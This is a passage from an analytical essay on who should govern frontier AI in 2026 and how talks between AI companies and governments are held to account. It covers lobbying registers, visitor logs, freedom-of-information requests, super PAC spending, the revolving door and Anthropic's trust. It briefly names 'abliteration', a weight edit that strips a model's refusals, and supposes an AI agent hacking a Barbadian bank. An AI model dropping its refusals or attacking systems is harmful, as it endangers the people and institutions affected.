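The strongest argument for letting elected governments command AI companies is that voters can remove a government but not Amodei or Zuckerberg. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, relied on this argument when he said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Companies sometimes agree. OpenAI called for binding national safety rules in September, according to Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026).

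An elected government may itself abuse AI. Secret police have always had more recordings than people to listen to them, but a capable model could process them all. Leaders who used AI to watch their opponents might avoid losing the next election. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about whether a supplier should be able to guard against such abuse. A company is a poor long-term guardian of civil liberties, since its next chief executive may think differently, but a company that refuses to allow such uses can at least give a court or a legislature time to act.

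This objection applies much more to command by one minister than to command by law. A statute that lawmakers have debated and judges can review lets the government make the final decision without letting any one official act unchecked. But such a statute still gives foreigners no say. About 77 million Americans voted for Trump in 2024, and the order of June 2026 cut off customers in countries where nobody could vote for or against him.

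### Should international bodies decide?

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, spoke for such countries on November 23, when her government and the United Nations held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. When asked, she said a frontier lab should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank, according to allAfrica (2026). She also wanted companies selling models to her government to provide a "kill switch" so it could cut the models off in an emergency. The switch would stop Barbadians from using a model that had gone wrong, but Barbados would need other governments' help to stop an attack by a model running in another country.

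At the end of the summit, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models. Guterres said that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", which he called the biggest transfer of power in human history. June's export-control order counts against that claim, but his case for oversight doesn't depend on the claim being true. The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments hold the makers to account, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported.

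Burnham proposed something smaller on November 30. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and he wants its members to agree to a "Manchester Compact" with four principles:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

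Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the experts might work inside the labs. He quoted a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier, and said that conversations with the labs, some of which thought governments needed to act, had partly prompted his intervention. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him, was less sure of the labs and pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham's plan puts elected governments in charge in principle, but for now he is asking the companies to be transparent rather than requiring it.

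The case for international bodies is that the harm crosses borders and most of the world has had no part in the discussion. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July had never before taken part in a dialogue about AI. But an international body can do only what its strongest members allow, and Trump had already rejected global regulation. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue his one-year deadline. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could block the compact.

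Nuclear inspections give some reason for hope. The International Atomic Energy Agency got its inspectors into power plants around the world largely because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from building bombs. An AI agency would need the United States and China to share a similar fear. Cyberattacks by criminals may be the best candidate, because they threaten both American and Chinese banks.

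### Should many people hold the technology?

Some people trust neither governments nor companies and would rather spread AI as widely as possible. Developers can help by publishing model weights for anyone to download. At Bridgetown, participants also proposed regional pools of chips that poorer countries could share. The attraction is that nobody could cut off a country that had its own copy of a good model and the computers to run it, and no single president or chief executive could use AI to dominate everyone else.

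The objection is that a dangerous model would also reach people who want to do harm, and nobody could recall it. The Paris Call mentions "abliteration", a technique that alters a downloaded model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. Suppose, with invented figures, that each holder of a very dangerous model has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster with it or letting it leak to someone who does. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then about 5% with five holders and more than 99% with 500.

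The calculation applies only to disasters that one holder can cause alone, such as an engineered disease. The danger of one party dominating the rest, by contrast, shrinks as more people have models of similar strength. Dispersal is therefore a good policy for models that translate or teach, but a bad one for a model that could help make a biological weapon. Somebody would have to test the models to find out which are dangerous, so even people who favour dispersal need an authority they trust.

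### Should AI make some of the decisions?

In November AI leaders argued over whether people should eventually hand some decisions to AI. Citing anonymous sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited Amodei's public remarks. He had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many other cases humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

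Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman wanted people to keep "agency over the future". Neither named Anthropic. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He opposed letting AI govern but thought it could often be right to let it drive a car or design a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported that Amodei also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. That charge is partly fair, since OpenAI sells agents that work for long periods with little supervision, but Anthropic sells such agents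 too.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is sensible. Nearly everyone agrees that a better driver has fewer crashes, so statistics can show when a computer should drive. But people want different things from a government, and no amount of data can settle whether a country should prefer lower taxes or shorter hospital queues.

Many government jobs combine paperwork with power over citizens, such as deciding who qualifies for a disability benefit. If an AI system does this work, officials who approve thousands of its recommendations a day will soon stop reading them. The company that trained the system would also influence its decisions, since developers shape how a model weighs a doctor's letter against a missing form. A ministry that couldn't check those decisions would have given the company more say over its citizens than any chief executive got at Évian.

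## Who holds these relations to account?

Dario Amodei had a private dinner with President Trump on September 27, 2026, and declined to answer reporters' questions about it the next day, according to Open Magazine's *Trump to Meet AI Leaders as Amodei, Altman Call for Slower Development*. No law required either man to say what they had discussed, although Amodei's company and Trump's government were still in a legal dispute.

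Accountability requires someone outside the relationship who can find out what happened, demand reasons for it, and then impose a consequence if the reasons are bad. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, described a similar sequence in 2007.

| Check | Rule in late 2026 | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| White House visitor records | The White House keeps them secret; the public can request them from 2034 | Before anyone can find out |
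| British ministers' meetings | Departments publish a name, a date and a short purpose every quarter | At finding out |
| US lobbying register | Companies report spending, topics and the bodies they lobbied every quarter | At finding out |
| British lobbying register | Covers consultants who lobby for paying clients, but not a company's own staff | Before anyone can find out, in most cases |
| Federal Advisory Committee Act | Most US advisory committees need balanced membership and open meetings | At demanding reasons, and only for formal committees |
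| Central bankers' diaries | The European Central Bank publishes its board members' diaries after three months | At finding out |
| Legislative hearings | Legislators question ministers and central bankers in public | Usually at demanding reasons |
| Courts | Judges can order the release of documents and block unlawful acts | Can reach a consequence, if someone has the right to sue |
| Stock-market disclosure | Listed companies must tell investors about important risks and contracts | Can reach a consequence, but mostly for shareholders |

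### Visitors, meetings and lobbyists

Barack Obama's White House published its visitor records, Trump's stopped doing so in 2017, and Joe Biden's resumed. In February 2025 a White House official confirmed that Trump would not release them in his second term either, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump White House will not release visitor logs* (2025). Each president could choose whether to publish because the law only requires access five years after a president leaves office, which for Trump means January 2034.

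Even that date is now in doubt. In April 2026 the Justice Department declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional, and in May a federal court ordered key White House staff to follow it anyway, according to *Trump Still Wants to Keep Presidential Records Secret* (2026) by American Oversight, one of the groups that sued. The administration appealed, arguing that the records belong to Trump, not the public. At an October hearing, judges pressed its lawyer to name some limit on the president's authority over the records (Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*).

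John Wonderlich of the Sunlight Foundation, a transparency group, told PolitiFact that the Obama administration's visitor records had helped reporters show how close Google was to the White House. But such records would not have covered the phone calls that stopped Trump's executive order in May 2026, or anything said at Évian.

British ministers have to disclose more, but under the current rules, the government publishes their hospitality every month and their meetings only every quarter (Cabinet Office, *Register of Ministers’ Gifts and Hospitality*). The public may therefore learn about a minister's free concert ticket before it learns about a meeting with OpenAI. The Cabinet Office (2026) published its ministers' meetings for January to March on June 25, so a meeting in early January went undisclosed for more than five months.

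The entries are also very short. One from the Cabinet Office (2025) shows that the minister Pat McFadden met the data-analysis company Palantir on April 17, 2025, to discuss how AI could increase productivity. It does not record what Palantir proposed or how McFadden replied. A report summarised by Local Government Lawyer found that departments still use generic descriptions, against official guidance, and leave significant gaps in the data.

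Poor records are much better than none. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) used official data to count AI-related lobbying of British ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament. It found 42 contacts in 2022 and about eleven times as many in 2025. Some of the rise may come from officials mentioning AI more often in their descriptions, but nobody can attempt this count for Trump's White House.

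Lobbying registers leave out most chief executives. In the United States, a person normally counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least 20% of their time for a client on lobbying. An executive who dines with the president once meets neither condition. Companies also don't have to name the officials they lobbied. Britain's register is narrower still, because staff who lobby for their own employer don't have to join it.

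In July 2026, Britain's Ethics and Integrity Commission, which can only advise the government on standards, called the system for making lobbying transparent "wholly inadequate". It wanted to raise the maximum fine tenfold to £75,000, according to the Morning Star's *Government watchdog calls for lobbying crackdown*. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026) reported that it also recommended a wider register. Four months later, Shone's *‘Coining it in the City’* (2026) described how top advisers to former prime minister Keir Starmer had set up advisory firms that experts warn can exploit loopholes in the lobbying law.

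Besides exempting the Fed, the Federal Advisory Committee Act covers only groups that the government sets up or uses to get collective advice, so officials can avoid it by asking each guest for a personal opinion. In 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force consulted oil companies in private. Courts eventually ruled that the act did not apply, because only government officials were formal members. The companies that signed Trump's accord in September 2026 agreed to meet regularly to set standards. If they meet without a government committee, the act probably won't open those meetings to the public.

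### Who can demand an answer

A central banker's diary shows who visited and when, but legislators can also ask what the visitors wanted. *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing* (Williams, 2026) reports that members of both parties raised worries about AI when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent testified to a House committee in September 2026. Officials can still avoid questions, and foreign executives may refuse to appear, as Mark Zuckerberg did when a British parliamentary committee asked him to testify in 2018.

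The US Congress can compel witnesses and documents, though the majority party mostly decides when. Democrats won back control in the November midterms, so they will run the committees from January 2027. They could demand companies' notes of talks with Trump. The White House would probably claim privilege over these talks, but a company has a weaker basis for that claim.

Courts have already revealed more about one negotiation than any register could have. Because Anthropic sued the Pentagon, the public can read Emil Michael's memorandum on the company and his email to Amodei, and Judge Lin could block the measures she found unlawful. But Anthropic had the right to sue because the government had harmed it. A voter who suspects that a president gave a company too good a deal usually has no right to sue.

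Since its share sale, Anthropic has had to report important risks and contracts, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Outsiders learned about its cloud contracts and the special share that keeps its founders in control from its prospectus. But stock-market rules don't require companies to list meetings with presidents, and Congress has repeatedly used spending bills to stop the market regulator from requiring them to disclose political donations. OpenAI will not face the same reporting duties as Anthropic until it lists its shares.

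### A Canadian email, and what a similar request would find elsewhere

On April 29, 2026, Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), emailed the technology, security and risk chiefs of banks and insurers. It warned that models such as Claude Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation", leaving less time to repair a flaw before someone exploits it. Regulators rarely name a product, Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*.

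The public learned about the email eleven weeks later, after Reuters obtained it through an access-to-information request. Officials had blacked out parts of it, including some of the advice. OSFI posted a public bulletin on AI on July 13, the week after Reuters sent it questions, according to *Canada Regulator Warns Banks About Cyber Risks of Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (Balu, 2026). The timing suggests the questions prompted the bulletin, although OSFI may have been preparing one already. By October it was discussing the subject openly. It was considering minimum standards for banks, according to *Canada’s banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks* (Chouiekh, 2026), and it devoted its autumn risk update to frontier AI (OSFI, 2026).

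The public therefore obtained a document and some reasons through the request, but did not learn what Anthropic had told Canadian officials. Prime Minister Mark Carney's office is exempt from the law used to make the request.

The Freedom of Information Act covers both the Treasury and the Fed, so a reporter who asked what they told bank chiefs about Mythos on April 7 might get the guest list, any slides and some emails. Officials can withhold a company's confidential business information, which would probably include much of Anthropic's briefing. They can also withhold their internal deliberations and records related to bank examinations. The exemption for bank examinations is broad enough that an American supervisor could use it to keep an email like OSFI's secret. If Bessent and Powell only talked and nobody took notes, there would be no record of what they said to release.

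The act doesn't cover the president's closest staff, but it does cover some offices around them. In 2018, the Trump administration released visitor logs for the White House budget, science and environmental offices to settle a lawsuit, according to Security Magazine's *White House Releases Visitor Logs After Lawsuit Settlement* (2018). A request today might therefore show that Sam Altman visited the president's science adviser, but not that he visited the president. The request might also take a long time. American Oversight says agencies have tried to close old requests unless the requesters confirm they are still interested. In August 2026, a federal court struck down the Energy Department's version of this policy.

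Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers the prime minister's office as well as ministries, and officials usually have to weigh the public interest before refusing a request. In 2025, the magazine New Scientist used the Act to obtain the technology secretary's ChatGPT queries. In response to another request, the government admitted that its memorandum with OpenAI had led to no trials.

A British request about Mythos would be less likely to succeed at the Bank of England. The act excludes the Bank's work on interest rates and its support for troubled banks, and financial law restricts the release of confidential information that the Bank receives from the firms it supervises. A reporter might get the general warning that the Bank sent to lenders, but probably not the lenders' replies. Test results from the AI Security Institute would be even harder to get, because officials could cite both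 national security and the developer's confidentiality.

### Political money

A super PAC is an American campaign committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It must name its donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit or company that doesn't reveal where its own money came from.

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and such nonprofits before the 2026 midterms, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). At its November rate, OpenAI takes in that much revenue in less than a day and a half. The donors include Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Marc Andreessen, who was then helping to lead the Fed's AI task force.

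The two main networks are Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from Brockman and investors in OpenAI. Public First, which says it wants tighter regulation, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Amodei gave Public First $1 million.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the party primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). They spent about 42% of it, $21.3 million, supporting or opposing a single New York candidate, Alex Bores, who had written a state bill to regulate AI. Bores lost in June, though that doesn't prove the money caused his defeat. He said afterwards that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

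Leading the Future then became more cautious. By October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million left, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. Just 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general election races. Observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. But a company that wants friendly votes on AI also has good reason to support candidates in safe seats, who may stay in Congress for decades. Unspent money can matter too, because a lawmaker considering AI regulation knows it could fund an opponent.

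Voters would often have struggled to tell what the money was for. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules. The Federal Election Commission can punish someone only if four of its six members vote to do so, and for much of 2025 it had too few members to vote.

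Anthropic itself has given millions of dollars, including $20 million in July, to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that none of it goes to elections. But if the nonprofit was already going to spend other donors' money on research or lobbying, it can use Anthropic's money for that and spend the other donors' money on campaigns instead. Anthropic wants regulation and Leading the Future's donors mostly want less of it, but in both cases a few rich people can make their views heard much more than other voters can.

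It is too early to say whether the money changed policy. Members of Congress put forward their proposals for strict AI laws after seeing what happened to Bores, so the money did not deter everyone.

### The revolving door

Rishi Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, 15 months after he left Downing Street. As prime minister, he had hosted Amodei there and at Bletchley Park. Former British ministers must seek advice before taking a job within two years of leaving office. The committee that gave this advice at the time told Sunak not to lobby the government for the companies, use privileged information from his time in office, or help with bids for government contracts. He said he would give his pay to a charity that he and his wife had founded.

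The conditions on Sunak ran for two years from his departure and ended in July 2026. Parliamentary rules still forbid him to lobby for pay while he is an MP. There is no public evidence that he broke the conditions, but the committee could not have punished him if he had. The government closed the committee that same month and gave its work to other bodies. The Ethics and Integrity Commission has since urged the government to explore sanctions for people who break the rules.

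George Osborne faced no conditions when he joined OpenAI in December 2025 to run its partnerships with countries. He had left the finance ministry in 2016. Peter Kyle and Altman signed Britain's memorandum with OpenAI five months before he arrived, so he can't have arranged it as an employee. OpenAI probably values him because finance ministers around the world know him and take his calls. A two-year rule doesn't address that, and a rule long enough to cover him would keep most former politicians out of ordinary jobs.

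In the United States, many senior officials may not lobby their old department for a year after leaving, and a lifetime ban covers specific matters, such as a contract, that they handled themselves. People also move from industry into government. David Sacks received written waivers in 2025 that let him work on AI policy for Trump while keeping some of his investments. The waivers made the conflict of interest public but did not remove it.

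Governments benefit from hiring people who have worked at AI labs, because they can tell when a company is exaggerating. But an official who hopes for a job at a lab may go easy on the company while still in office. This won't appear in any register, because the company doesn't have to ask for lenient treatment.

### Can a company check itself?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outsiders who can appoint some of the company's directors and advise its leaders on AI's risks. Ben Bernanke, who led the Fed through the 2008 financial crisis, joined on July 9, 2026. The other trustees are Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who heads a defence think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) reports that trustees own no Anthropic shares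 and are paid only for their time.

The power to appoint directors matters because a board can dismiss a chief executive. The trust used this power in 2025 to appoint Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Trustees without shares have less reason than investors to want a risky model on sale quickly.

Critics doubt that the trust could prevail in a serious dispute. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, pointed out the following year that Anthropic had not published the size of that majority. The founders have also held their special share since the share sale, so it is doubtful that the trustees could overrule them. The trustees don't have to explain themselves to the public, which has no say in choosing them.

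Such powers can be hard to use, as OpenAI's nonprofit board found in 2023. It dismissed Altman on November 17, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last, partly because they never gave the staff a convincing explanation.

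Bernanke knows better than almost anyone how trouble spreads between banks, so he could ask useful questions about a model like Mythos. His appointment may also help Anthropic with central bankers who trust him, even if he never contacts them for the company. He left the Fed in 2014, too long ago for any cooling-off rule to matter here.

Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic would also give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" to check its safety measures and report on incidents. This could do more than the trust to show outsiders what is happening, if the evaluators can publish their findings without the heavy redactions that the MP Liam Byrne criticised.

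### The lawsuit of November 2026

On November 12, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. They relied on California's unfair competition law, which lets private parties sue over business practices that break other laws. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, including developing superintelligence and using AI systems to improve themselves.

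The nonprofits allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. They also say they have had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with these dangers (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The diversion claim matters because private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by spending its own resources to counter a threat.

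The complaint quotes the executives' own warnings. Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. These remarks make it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but a judge would still need to decide which law they have broken. California courts can also refuse to issue an order that would require them to regulate a complicated industry, so a complete freeze seems unlikely. By mid-November, the defendants had not filed responses and no court had ruled.

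The suit could still partly succeed. If it survives the first attempts to dismiss it, the companies may have to hand over internal documents about risks they have discussed publicly only in general terms. But the suit could also lead lawyers to tell executives to stop warning people, if each warning can become evidence against them.

### The case for private talks

Some secrecy is necessary. Anthropic told officials about thousands of unrepaired software flaws, and publishing the details would have helped criminals. An executive may also be more willing to admit that a model has misbehaved if competitors won't find out, and a minister may ask a basic question in private that would be embarrassing to ask in public.

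These are good reasons to protect what people say, at least for a while, but much weaker reasons to hide that a meeting took place. In 2017, Trump's White House cited national security and privacy when it stopped publishing visitor records. The National Security Archive (2017), a group that campaigns for open records, replied that releasing nearly 6 million Obama-era records had caused no such problems. Obama's policy also let officials withhold records of especially sensitive visits.

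Privacy can make people more candid, but it can also make them less honest, because a company can tell different audiences different things. Altman publicly called for licensing in 2023, but the European Commission later had to release requests showing that OpenAI had privately sought lighter rules.

### What might work better

Recusal, or staying out of decisions that affect one's own interests, works well for a narrow decision such as a contract. It works badly for an AI investor hired to advise a government on AI as a whole, because they would have to stay out of the entire job. Disclosure and trading limits would suit the leaders of the Fed's task force better.

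Cooling-off periods are best at protecting recent inside information. AI changes quickly, so a former minister's knowledge of the government's plans will mostly be out of date after two years. Adding penalties to the two-year rule would be more useful than lengthening it. A ban on contacting former colleagues is also less restrictive than a ban on taking the job, because the company can still use the person's expertise.

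Faster publication would help most with meetings. The US government imposed and lifted its export controls on Anthropic in less than three weeks in June 2026, so a quarterly list of meetings would have come out long after anyone could object. Two official British bodies have called for monthly publication, and the government replied that it would consider this once it had built a single publishing platform, according to Spotlight on Corruption (2024).

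Canada already requires something similar of lobbyists. Companies there that lobby regularly must report arranged conversations with senior officials by the middle of the following month, giving the official's name and the subject. The rule doesn't cover some talks that officials request, which is a serious gap when prime ministers invite the executives. A version that covered invitations from both sides would have put Anthropic's briefings about Mythos on the public list by mid-May. An entry giving the subject as "cybersecurity" would have shown legislators whom to question without giving hackers anything useful.
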